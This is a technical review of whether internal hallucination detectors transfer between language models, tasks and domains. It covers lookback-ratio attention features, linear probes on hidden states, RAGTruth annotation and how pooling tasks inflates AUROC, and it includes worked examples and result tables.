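# Do Internal Detectors of Unfaithful Text Transfer Between Language Models, Tasks and Domains?

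## What internal detectors read, and what it means for one to transfer

Large language models often work from text they are given, as when a user asks for a summary of a news article or a search system retrieves a few passages for the model to answer a question from. Their output sometimes contains statements that the supplied text does not support. An internal detector is a small classifier that tries to catch these statements using the numbers a model computes as it processes the text, rather than the words alone. The classifier takes very little computation to run, but training it requires labeled examples, and researchers have often built such detectors for one model and tested them on data much like the training data. Developers often replace their models and users find new tasks for them, so a detector's practical value depends a good deal on whether it transfers, meaning that it still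 works after such a change.

### Unfaithful text and incorrect text

In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) had a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B, summarize a news article about an Alaska Airlines ramp agent. According to the article, the agent started work at 5 a.m. and was due to finish at 2:30 p.m. The summary added that the agent had been working overtime and was reportedly exhausted. Nothing in the article supports either detail. Such text is unfaithful, meaning that the source text contradicts it or does not support it. Many papers call it "contextual hallucination."

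Incorrect text is false about the world, whatever the source contains. Unfaithful text is often also incorrect, but text can be one without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article did not mention the year of the election, but one model's summary placed it in 2016. The date was correct but unfaithful, because the model had not taken it from the article. The same summary got the candidate's name wrong. A model that accurately repeats an error in the source produces text that is faithful but incorrect.

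Cases like the 2016 date are not rare. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 labeled model answers, separately tags unsupported statements that may still be true. The tag covers 1,928 of the 14,289 unfaithful spans (13.5%), and between 25% and 37% of those in question answering, depending on which model wrote the answers.

The difference matters because studies of internal detectors do not all use the same label. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge each answer by the supplied document only, with instructions to disregard outside knowledge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a model with web search to check the names, dates and citations in an answer against outside sources, so its labels mark incorrect text. If someone trains a detector on one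 of these labels and tests it on the other, part of any drop in performance may come from the change of label, not from the model's internals.

### Attention weights and the lookback ratio

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which the model's layers revise in turn. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

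Each layer also contains attention heads, which control how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. At every step a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in all.

Chuang and colleagues started from the hypothesis that unfaithful text goes with a shift in these weights, away from the source and towards what the model has just written. To measure the shift they defined the lookback ratio. For one head at one step, let A(source) be the average weight on a source token and A(new) the average weight on a token generated so far. Then

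lookback ratio = A(source) / (A(source) + A(new)).

Suppose the source has four tokens, with weights 0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25, and the model has written two tokens, with weights 0.30 and 0.10. The source average is 0.60 / 4 = 0.15, and the average for the new text is 0.40 / 2 = 0.20. The ratio is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.43.

The ratio falls below one half even though 60% of the weight lies on the source, because the formula compares averages rather than totals. With a source of 400 tokens and 20 generated tokens, the same 60/40 split gives a ratio of about 0.07. So the lookback ratio depends on where the head attends and also on the lengths of the source and the answer, which can vary widely between tasks.

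A single head is a weak detector, so Chuang and colleagues use all 1,024. They average each head's ratio over a span of text and train a classifier on the list of averages.

### Linear probes

That classifier is a logistic regression. Applied to hidden states, the same arithmetic gives a linear probe, a tool that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced to study what the layers of a neural network represent. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant. The probe computes

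p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into a value between 0 and 1. With a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (1, −2), weights w = (0.8, −0.3) and b = −0.5, the sum is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9, and p is about 0.71. If the training labels use 1 for unfaithful text, the probe puts the probability that this text is unfaithful at 71%. (Chuang and colleagues use 1 for faithful text, so their scores run the other way.)

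Researchers must also decide which hidden state to read. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, use the hidden state at the full stop that ends the last sentence. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at a layer near the middle of the model. Obeso and colleagues score each token separately, using a layer near the top of the model.

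In all these detectors, each learned weight is tied to a fixed position in the input, which makes changing models difficult. Weight number 300 always multiplies the 300th number in the input list, whether that number is a hidden-state value or the lookback ratio of a particular head. The 300th number keeps its role within one model but may reflect something else entirely in another, and the classifier cannot detect the change.

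### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfaithful example a higher score than a random faithful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score faithful examples higher.

Suppose a detector gives two unfaithful answers scores of 0.45 and 0.30, and two faithful answers scores of 0.35 and 0.20. The unfaithful answer scores higher in three of the four possible unfaithful–faithful pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. But a user who flags everything above 0.5 would flag nothing. If the detector added 0.3 to every score, three of the four answers would exceed 0.5, and the AUROC would still be 0.75. AUROC measures how well the scores rank unfaithful answers above faithful ones, but it doesn't show where to put the threshold or whether a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance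 that the answer is unfaithful.

Rathmayr and colleagues compared their best probe with LettuceDetect-large, a classifier that reads only the text. The probe had a higher AUROC (0.894 against 0.864) but, with the threshold at 0.5, a lower F1 score (0.763 against 0.792). F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags. A detector could therefore keep its AUROC when moved to a new model, task or domain and still be of little use until somebody finds a new threshold.

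### RAGTruth

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from a single dataset. Niu and colleagues assembled 2,965 inputs for three tasks and collected one answer to each from each of six models, for a total of 17,790 answers. The 989 question-answering inputs pair an everyday question with three retrieved passages. For each of the 1,033 data-to-text inputs, the model writes an overview of a restaurant or bar from a structured Yelp record, which holds fields such as opening hours and outdoor seating along with up to three customer reviews. The remaining 943 inputs are news articles to summarize. The six models are GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2.

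Two annotators read each answer independently and marked the exact spans that the source contradicts or does not support. They agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, and a third review settled the larger disagreements. For example, one answer mentions "takeout and delivery" where the record lists only takeout, and the annotators marked the delivery as baseless. A span also counts as unfaithful when a field in a Yelp record is empty and the model writes as if the answer were "no". Another team might not have chosen this convention, and such cases make up 11.5% of all spans. Answers contain marked spans far more often in data-to-text than in the other two tasks, which complicates any score computed over all three together.

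The standard split sets aside 450 inputs for testing, 150 per task, which gives 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers. Many detectors score whole answers and treat an answer as unfaithful if it contains at least one marked span.

The choice of models is a limitation for internal detectors. OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so a detector can read the states of the model that wrote the answer only for the four open-weight models. All six models date from 2023, but later teams have added newer ones. According to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another internal detector, one group annotated answers from Llama-3-8B. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added three more models, including two from the Qwen2.5 family, but used a larger Qwen model to label the spans. When they checked 90 of these answers by hand, the labeling model had seldom missed an unfaithful span but had often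 flagged supported statements in question answering and data-to-text, so results on these three models partly measure agreement with another model's judgment.

### Five things called transfer

"Transfer" refers to at least five setups in this literature. They differ in what stays fixed and what the new setting must provide, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the others.

The mildest change keeps the model and moves the detector to a new task or domain. Chuang and colleagues trained a detector on Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to questions and tested it on the same model's summaries of news articles, then did the reverse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests between the tasks of RAGTruth, and between RAGTruth and SQuAD, a separate question-answering dataset.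 The model and all the detector's weights stay fixed, so every number the detector reads keeps its position and role. The detector needs only texts from the new setting, unless someone wants to measure its performance or reset its threshold, which also requires labels.

In direct transfer, the detector's weights stay fixed, and it reads attention weights or hidden states from a new model. Both models must supply the same number of values, which rules out many pairs, such as Llama-2-7B with 1,024 heads and Llama-2-13B with 1,600. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, so a lookback detector for one will run on the other, but its scores are meaningful only if heads in the same position have similar functions in both models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues handle unequal lengths by padding the shorter lists with zeros, but they also train this detector on five models at once, so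 their method is not purely direct transfer.

A fitted mapping converts the new model's ratios into inputs for the old classifier. Chuang and colleagues took answers written by the 7B model and ran the 13B model over the same text, which gave them 1,024 ratios per example from the 7B model and 1,600 from the 13B model. They then fitted a linear regression that reconstructs each 7B ratio from all the 13B ratios, and the old classifier scores the reconstructed ratios. The classifier stays fixed, and the method needs text that both models have processed but no new labels. Nearly all the fitted parameters in the combined detector depend on data from the new model, because the regression has about 1.6 million parameters and the classifier has 1,025. Chuang and colleagues describe this as transfer without retraining, which is true only of the classifier. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried a much simpler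 mapping, which pairs individual heads with similar average ratios and needs only the unlabeled example it is about to score.

A detector can also be trained on several models and run on one it has never seen. In their main design, Bar-Shalom and colleagues hold out each of six models in turn and train on labeled data from the other five. Their network is designed to depend as little as possible on an attention head's position, and it accepts models of different sizes. After training, the detector's weights stay fixed. It takes as input the unseen model's attention weights and the probabilities that model gave to its own tokens, and needs no labels or fitting for that model. Training does require labeled answers from several other models.

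The last arrangement avoids the problem of matching two models' internals. A second model, the observer, reads the source and the finished answer but writes nothing, and the probe reads the observer's hidden states. Both O'Neill and colleagues and Rathmayr and colleagues use this method. When the generator changes, the observer, layer and probe stay the same. The method needs only the generator's text, so it also covers generators whose weights are secret. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on one observer works on another, but they expect that it does not.

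Refitting a detection method on each model does not test whether a trained detector transfers, though papers sometimes present it as evidence of generality. Obeso and colleagues trained separate probes for five models from four families, and the method worked on each. O'Neill and colleagues found that probes do well in the middle layers of Gemma-2 models from 2B to 27B parameters, but they trained a new probe for every model and layer. Results like these suggest that many models carry a usable signal, which is a precondition for transfer. Obeso and colleagues also found that labeled answers from one model can train an effective probe on another. Reusing labels falls between refitting and transfer, because it saves the expensive annotation but still requires a training run on the new model.

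## The view that attention ratios carry over between tasks and model sizes

Chuang and colleagues first argued that a trained detector can transfer from one task to another and from a 7B model to a 13B model. Their detector, Lookback Lens, is the logistic regression on 1,024 lookback ratios described above. They expected it to transfer because an attention ratio describes a model's behavior coarsely and leaves out what the text is about.

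The 4,096 numbers in a hidden state carry topic, grammar, tone and whatever else the model uses to predict the next word, so a probe trained on a thousand news summaries can easily pick up patterns peculiar to news. For example, it might learn to flag sums of money in celebrity stories as unfaithful, which would help on other celebrity stories but not on questions about medieval history. A lookback ratio cannot encode topic as directly, and it lies between 0 and 1 for every head of every model.

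This argument is plausible, but the ratio still depends partly on the text's content. For example, a head that copies names will behave differently in a text full of names. Common units are also not enough to ensure transfer between models. Chuang and colleagues make that transfer conditional on a correlation between the two models' attention patterns, which only an experiment can establish.

### From questions to summaries and back

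For the task test, Llama-2-7B-Chat summarized 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answered 2,655 real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset. Each query came with three documents, and the answer was in the middle one. GPT-4o judged every output and listed the unsupported phrases. It accepted 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers.

Human reviewers checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, and their majority judgment matched 68 of 70 verdicts on summaries and 47 of 50 on answers. The summaries came from XSum, a set of BBC articles, rather than from CNN/DM. The reviewers gave one yes-or-no judgment per example, which is weak evidence about where an unsupported phrase begins and ends. The detector's labels depend on those boundaries.

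Chuang and colleagues divided the outputs into examples in two ways. With predefined spans, each unsupported phrase is one unfaithful example. The faithful examples are the text before the first unsupported phrase, the text after the last one, and whole outputs that contain none. With sliding windows, every run of eight tokens is an example, and it is unfaithful if it overlaps any part of an unsupported phrase. In practice, a detector has to use something like windows, because nobody has marked the unsupported phrases in advance.

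The table gives AUROC for Lookback Lens and for a linear probe on the hidden states of layer 28, the better-known kind of detector.

| Detector | Trained on | Spans, same task | Spans, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Layer-28 probe | Questions | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |
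| Layer-28 probe | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

With predefined spans, Lookback Lens and the probe perform about equally well. Lookback Lens does better when both are trained on question answering and tested on summarization. The probe does better in the other direction, where it scores slightly higher on the new task than on the task it was trained on. The predicted advantage of Lookback Lens therefore appears in only one direction.

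The probe and Lookback Lens do differ when tested on windows of text. The probe drops from about 0.97 or 0.95 on its own task to less than 0.6 on the other, while Lookback Lens drops from about 0.86 to 0.66. Giving the probe more inputs does not help. Chuang and colleagues combined four layers into 16,384 numbers and got 0.588 and 0.592 on the other task. This is the best evidence for their view, because a compact, well-chosen set of inputs transferred better than one sixteen times as large.

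Still, 0.66 means the detector puts a random pair of windows in the wrong order about one time in three. A text classifier that the team fine-tuned on the same summaries, without access to the model's internals, scored 0.649 on the question-answering windows, against 0.660 for Lookback Lens. In the other direction, the text classifier scored only 0.530. The attention weights therefore added almost nothing to transfer from summaries to question answering, though they added a good deal in the reverse direction.

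The higher scores for predefined spans also need care, because the unfaithful examples are phrases, while many of the faithful ones are whole answers or long openings. The lookback ratio varies with the position and length of the text, so a detector could get part of its 0.85 from these differences alone. Window scores on the task used for training have a different problem. Neighboring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so unless all the windows of an answer fall on the same side of the split between training and test data, a detector can score well on held-out windows by matching near-duplicates.

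### Rebuilding the 7B model's heads from the 13B model's

In the head mapping described above, both models process answers that the 7B model wrote, and a linear regression rebuilds the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's. For one example, let x be the list of 1,024 averaged ratios from the 7B model and z the list of 1,600 from the 13B model. The regression's prediction of x is

x̂ = Mz + c,

where M is a grid of coefficients with 1,024 rows and 1,600 columns, and c is a list of 1,024 constants. The 7B classifier, with its old weights w and constant b, then reads x̂ in place of x.

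A toy case has two heads in the source model and three in the target. Let the rows of M be (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.6), and let c = (0, 0.1). Suppose the target model's ratios for some answer are z = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5). The rebuilt source ratios are

x̂₁ = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50

x̂₂ = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.52.

If the old classifier has w = (3, −2) and b = −0.2, its sum is 1.50 − 1.04 − 0.20 = 0.26, which σ turns into a 56% probability that the answer is faithful.

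The same result comes out without rebuilding anything. Each target head affects the sum through both rebuilt heads, so its total weight is its column of M multiplied by w. For the first target head this is 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.1, and for the other two it is 1.5 and −1.2. The constant becomes −0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.4. Then 1.1 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 is again 0.26. In general,

w·(Mz + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·z + (w·c + b),

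where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The mapped detector is therefore an ordinary linear detector on the 13B model's 1,600 heads, with weights Mᵀw. What distinguishes it from a freshly trained one is where the weights come from. The labels shaped w, on the 7B model, and the regression that produced M used no labels at all.

If X and Z are tables with one column per example, and the constants are left out, least squares gives M = XZ⁺, where Z⁺, the pseudoinverse of Z, depends only on the 13B model's ratios. So wᵀM = (wᵀX)Z⁺, where wᵀX is the list of the old detector's scores on the 7B model, before σ. Predicting 1,024 heads and then weighting them is therefore equivalent to training one linear model on the 13B ratios to predict those scores.

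This makes the method easier to understand, but it also weakens the reading that a good result means heads in the 13B model resemble particular heads in the 7B model. A good result requires only that the 1,600 ratios together predict one number. The mapped detector also reproduces the old one's mistakes along with its successes.

Chuang and colleagues fitted the regression by ordinary least squares with the default settings of the Python library scikit-learn, which do not penalize large coefficients. This is risky with so many heads. Each 7B ratio needs 1,600 coefficients and a constant, and there were 1,000 summaries. If each summary supplies one example, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so infinitely many choices of M fit the training data perfectly. The library then returns the one with the smallest coefficients. On the same assumption, the 2,655 question-answering outputs would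 supply about 1.7 examples per coefficient. Cutting outputs into spans or windows produces more examples, but those from the same output are very similar.

The heads are also strongly correlated with one another, as Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) found in *AggTruth*, a later study of attention-based detectors. Least squares tends to give unstable coefficients when inputs are strongly correlated, and the usual remedy is ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The published results may therefore understate what a linear mapping can do.

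### The cost of moving to 13B

To measure how much performance is lost in the transfer, Chuang and colleagues compared the mapped detector with one trained directly on the 13B model's ratios. In two of the three settings, the task changes along with the model. For the third, they labeled outputs for 2,499 further questions from the Natural Questions training set, so that both detectors could be trained on some questions and tested on others.

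| Training → test | Spans, 13B detector | Spans, mapped from 7B | Windows, 13B detector | Windows, mapped from 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| Questions → questions | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

With predefined spans, the mapped detector scores 0.105, 0.061 and 0.127 below a detector trained on the 13B model with the same data. It is still well above chance throughout, even though it saw no labels from the new model's side. Chuang and colleagues describe the last row as even closer to same-model performance. That row has the mapped detector's highest score but also the widest gap, so holding the task fixed did not reduce the loss from changing models.

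The much smaller losses with windows (0.016, 0.003 and 0.013) are little evidence of transfer, because the detector trained on the 13B model is weak. It scores 0.604 in the first row, so even a mapping that destroyed all the information would have lowered the score by only about 0.10. All the scores also come from single runs, and differences this small could easily change sign in another run.

The last row casts some doubt on the earlier numbers for the 7B model. Lookback Lens scored 0.871 on question-answering windows with that model when it trained on other windows from the same dataset. With the 13B model and separate training questions, it scored 0.637. The prompts changed as well as the model, because the extra training questions came with only the document that held the answer, but scores for predefined spans did not fall. Near-duplicate windows in the first experiment would explain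 this pattern. If so, much of the fall from 0.87 to 0.66 in the task test was not due to the change of task.

Matys and colleagues provide some support for this. They retrained Lookback Lens on the 7B model's answers to Natural Questions, and it scored 0.833 in cross-validation on that dataset. It scored 0.752 on HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, and 0.643 and 0.681 on two sets of summaries. Close to half of the drop between Natural Questions and the summaries was therefore already present on HotpotQA, where the task was still question answering.

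The 13B experiment is also limited because the 7B model wrote the labeled text and the 13B model only read it. Chuang and colleagues argue that attention weights are more meaningful when a model reads its own output, and give this as a reason for not using an existing dataset of GPT-3.5 answers. The detection scores therefore cover only the 13B model's reading of another model's text. The evidence on text it wrote itself comes from a different experiment.

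### Using the detector to guide writing

A working detector should be able to improve text as the model writes it. Chuang and colleagues designed a guided decoding procedure in which the model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each. The detector scores each continuation from its average lookback ratios, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. The procedure has to choose among short passages because all candidates for the next token share the same attention weights at any one step.

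The first test of guided decoding used the 7B model and an attention-ratio detector trained only on CNN/DM summaries. On XSum, which has new articles but the same task, GPT-4o accepted 49.0% of summaries from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Guidance from the attention-ratio detector raised this to 58.6%. Guidance from the hidden-state probes gave between 47.5% and 48.9%, which is no improvement over greedy decoding.

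On Natural Questions, Lookback Lens raised the score from 71.2% to 74.2%. The hidden-state probes, which had transferred poorly in the windows test, achieved most of the same gain, reaching between 73.0% and 73.9%. The score is the share of outputs that contain the known right answer, so it measures correctness rather than faithfulness. In a third test, GPT-4o rated the second turns of conversations from 1 to 10 for faithfulness to the earlier turn. Lookback Lens raised the average rating from 6.08 to 6.27, while the probes lowered it to between 5.49 and 5.71.

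Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), includes these experiments and gives the results for the 13B model. The XSum figures are the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o accepted, and the Natural Questions figures are the percentage of correct answers.

| Guidance for the 13B model | CNN/DM → XSum | Questions → questions | CNN/DM → questions |
|---|---|---|---|
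| None (greedy decoding) | 52.9 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Detector trained on 13B | 57.9 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Detector mapped from 7B | 56.1 | 76.4 | 73.7 |

When the task stays the same, the mapped detector helps in both cases. The gain on XSum is 3.2 points, or 32 summaries in 1,000. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, so the result suggests a real gain but doesn't establish one. The 9.6-point gain on the 7B model is far larger than that error. On questions, the mapped detector beats the one trained on the 13B model by 0.8 points. A lossy mapping is unlikely to improve a detector, so this gap probably shows roughly how much chance affects these scores.

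When the task and the model change together, the gain disappears, and the mapped detector scores 73.7%, slightly below greedy decoding. Chuang attributes this to the larger shift in the data and leaves the case for future work. It is unclear how much of the failure comes from the mapping, because the detector trained on the 13B model gains only 0.8 points on the same change of task, compared with 3 points on the 7B model.

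### Which heads and layers carry the signal

A detector that relies on a few heads would be fragile in a new model, where those heads might have no counterpart. Chuang and colleagues tested for this reliance by retraining the 7B classifier on only the heads with the largest weights, positive or negative. The AUROC scores are for predefined spans on the other task.

| Heads kept | Questions → summaries | Summaries → questions |
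|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 50 | 0.823 | 0.803 |
| 100 | 0.828 | 0.811 |
| All 1,024 | 0.853 | 0.820 |

Using a tenth of the attention heads recovers most of the performance. A detector with only ten heads is decent at finding unfaithful answers but much worse at finding unfaithful summaries, so using very few heads is risky when the task changes.

Heads with positive weights fit the simple hypothesis that a model attends less to the source when it writes something unfaithful, but for heads with negative weights, more attention to the new text goes with faithful output. The hundred most positive heads alone give 0.754 and 0.744, and the hundred most negative give 0.744 and 0.730. Neither set does as well as the hundred heads with the largest weights regardless of sign. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads tie the text to its source while the negative ones keep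 it consistent with itself.

The detector relies on the balance between two groups of heads, not on a general tendency to "look back less", so it will transfer only if that balance holds in the new task or model. If a head that counted as evidence of faithfulness in one task behaves the opposite way in another, the classifier will add its contribution with the wrong sign.

The signal is also spread across the model's layers. Layers 13 to 16 alone score 0.812 when transferred from questions to summaries and 0.782 in reverse, and layers 17 to 20 score almost the same. The first four layers are much weaker, at 0.696 and 0.640. In the last twelve layers, each group of four scores between 0.64 and 0.67 from questions to summaries, but between 0.71 and 0.75 in reverse. No group scores as high as all 32 layers together. A mapping to another model therefore has to preserve information from many parts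 of the model, though errors in any one head should do limited damage.

Matys and colleagues objected that this ablation stopped at a tenth of the heads and used only predefined spans. They used windows and a different attention feature, the total weight each head puts on the supplied passage. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a detector trained on questions scored 0.582 on XSum with all heads and 0.670 with 48% of them. In the other direction, dropping heads made hardly any difference. However, they chose among selection methods by performance on the test sets, so the gain on XSum is probably somewhat overstated.

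### Replications and newer models

The same study contains the most direct replication of the task test. Matys and colleagues ran the classifiers released by Chuang's team and also used that team's code to retrain them on new outputs from Llama-2-7B-Chat. They again used eight-token windows and labels from GPT-4o. The table also includes Matys and colleagues' own passage-attention detector and a hidden-state probe.

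| Detector | Questions → XSum | Questions → CNN/DM | Summaries → HotpotQA | Summaries → Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, original report | – | 0.661 | – | 0.660 |
| Lookback Lens, released classifiers | 0.666 | 0.635 | 0.506 | 0.506 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Total attention to the passage | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.724 | 0.660 |
| Layer-24 probe | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.707 | 0.628 |

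The original finding holds up well for transfer from questions to summaries, but not from summaries to questions. In the latter case, both versions of Lookback Lens fall almost to chance, and the hidden-state probe, which was expected to transfer worse, transfers considerably better.

Prompts may be part of the reason. The numerator of the lookback ratio averages attention over the whole prompt, including the instructions and question, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues compute it the same way when they use the ratio as a baseline. A longer instruction can therefore change the ratio even if the model attends to the source exactly as before. Matys and colleagues used different prompts from the original ones, which could well have made the released classifiers less reliable. The new prompts do not fully explain why the retrained classifiers failed, since those were trained on outputs from the new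 prompts.

The outputs differed more than one might expect, given that the model, the datasets and the judge were the same. GPT-4o accepted 74.4% of the new CNN/DM summaries, compared with 49.6% in the original experiment, and 54.9% of the new answers to Natural Questions, compared with 67.8%. Two teams can evidently run what looks like the same experiment and train their detectors on rather different mixtures of errors.

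The passage-attention detector shows that attention weights can carry a signal from summaries to questions. It leaves out the weights on the instructions and the new text, and sums the weights on the passage instead of averaging them. It keeps its advantage in this direction without head selection, scoring 0.722 and 0.660 with all heads included. From questions to XSum, its advantage depends on selecting heads, since with all heads it scores 0.582, below the retrained Lookback Lens at 0.643. The replication is therefore stronger evidence against the specific ratio Lookback Lens uses than against coarse attention features in general.

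Matys and colleagues extended that broader idea to three newer models, with a new detector for each, but did not run Lookback Lens on them because its code was hard to adapt. On Llama-3.1-8B, their detector used how far each head's attention to the passage departs from the average in its layer. Trained on questions, it scored 0.689 and 0.722 on the two sets of summaries, against 0.606 and 0.623 for a layer-24 probe. Trained on summaries, it scored 0.766 on HotpotQA and 0.853 on Natural Questions, against 0.860 and 0.768 for the probe. On Gemma-2-9B, a last-layer probe trained on summaries scored 0.316 on HotpotQA, far below chance, while the passage-attention detector scored 0.749. Attention features seem to fail less badly than hidden states, though they do not always score higher.

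Other successors keep the feature but choose the heads anew. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) describes a detector for models as large as Llama-3.1-70B that keeps the heads whose lookback ratios differ most between positive and negative training examples. *COMPASS* (2025) describes a detector that uses only attention features and runs while the model writes. It was trained on answers from Llama-2-7B and 13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5. When the estimated risk is high, the system rescales selected heads.

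*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what stays the same across model sizes. The team passed the question-answering part of RAGTruth through four Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 8B parameters, and trained a classifier for each model on the same seven attention statistics. They had chosen these statistics once, on another dataset, from a pool that includes the lookback ratio. AUROC was between 0.838 and 0.856 for all four models. The choice of features carried over with no visible loss, but the team refitted the weights and the number of heads for every model, so the result supports a much weaker claim than the 7B-to-13B experiment does.

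The same team also tested a reduced Lookback Lens on HaluBench, a benchmark that combines six datasets in areas such as medicine and finance. They ran the answers through Qwen3-8B and averaged the lookback ratios of at most ten heads, chosen with about 150 labeled examples from one dataset. The detector's mean score was 0.66 on the dataset used to choose the heads and 0.51 on the other five. Individual results varied widely. Heads chosen on RAGTruth scored 0.88 there and 0.47 on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, but heads chosen on PubMedQA scored 0.80 on RAGTruth. Heads chosen on CovidQA scored 0.31 on RAGTruth, well below chance. Choosing heads on all six datasets together did not help, and gave a mean score of 0.48.

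This result counts strongly against the idea that a few heads measure attention to the source in every domain. It counts less against the full detector, because a plain average over ten heads cannot weight them or give some a negative sign, and the original ablation had already shown that both the number of heads and their signs matter.

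## The view that detectors learn their dataset, not unfaithfulness

Dubanowska and colleagues offer a general explanation for failures like the ones on HaluBench. A dataset usually has features that happen to correlate with its unfaithful label, such as prompt layout or answer length. A detector can learn these features instead of unfaithfulness and still score well on held-out examples from the same dataset, because those examples share the features. It then fails on a new task or dataset where the features are missing or correlate with the faithful label. If this is right, better measures of attention will not help much, because the problem is in the training data.

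Their main examples are two well-known detectors. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) combines two measurements. The first is how closely each new token resembles the source tokens that certain attention heads focus on. The second is how much the layers thought to store knowledge from training change the model's next-token prediction. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is a small neural network that uses the hidden state at one layer to predict whether a statement is true.

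### How pooling three tasks inflates a score

Published results for ReDeEP on RAGTruth combine three tasks into one AUROC, but the tasks differ greatly in how often the answers are unfaithful. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, annotators marked unfaithful text in 86% of data-to-text overviews, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tested a rule that ignores the answer. It labels every data-to-text overview unfaithful and everything else faithful. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.733 for ReDeEP and 0.704 for SAPLMA.

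The rule's score follows from the base rates alone. When a detector gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is

(1 + share of unfaithful answers flagged − share of faithful answers flagged) / 2.

The test set has 150 answers per task from this model. Some classifiers in the study flagged every answer, so their precision equals the share of answers that are unfaithful, which works out to 123 overviews, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. The rule flags all 150 overviews, which make up 123 of the 226 unfaithful answers (54.4%) and 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12.1%), so its AUROC is (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2, or 0.712.

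Nearly all of ReDeEP's advantage over guessing comes from comparisons between tasks. The test set contains 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of an unfaithful and a faithful answer, and only 27% of these pairs come from a single task. Another 48% match an unfaithful overview with a faithful answer from one of the other tasks. A detector that only scores overviews higher than other answers gets all of that 48% right. With half credit for ties, it gets 79% of all mixed pairs, meaning those that span two tasks. ReDeEP's published scores imply that it orders about 80% of the mixed pairs correctly and about 55% of the same-task pairs.

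The table gives ReDeEP's AUROC for answers from three models, first by task and then for all tasks together. The last column gives the AUROC of the rule based on the task alone.

| Model | Data-to-text | Questions | Summaries | All tasks | Task rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.71–0.73 |

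In every row, the pooled score is well above all three task scores. Pooling could also mislead someone comparing model sizes. ReDeEP's pooled score rises from 0.732 on the 7B model to 0.818 on the 13B model, which makes unfaithful text look easier to detect in the larger model. But the rule's score rises by slightly more, because the tasks' base rates are further apart for the 13B model, where 95% of overviews and 31% of summaries are unfaithful.

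The individual task scores are imprecise. Only 27 of the 7B model's test overviews are faithful, so a random detector's score on that task would have a standard error of about 0.06. ReDeEP's score of 0.395 is below chance, but not by enough to show that it ranks overviews backwards. Its score of 0.636 on questions is clearly above chance.

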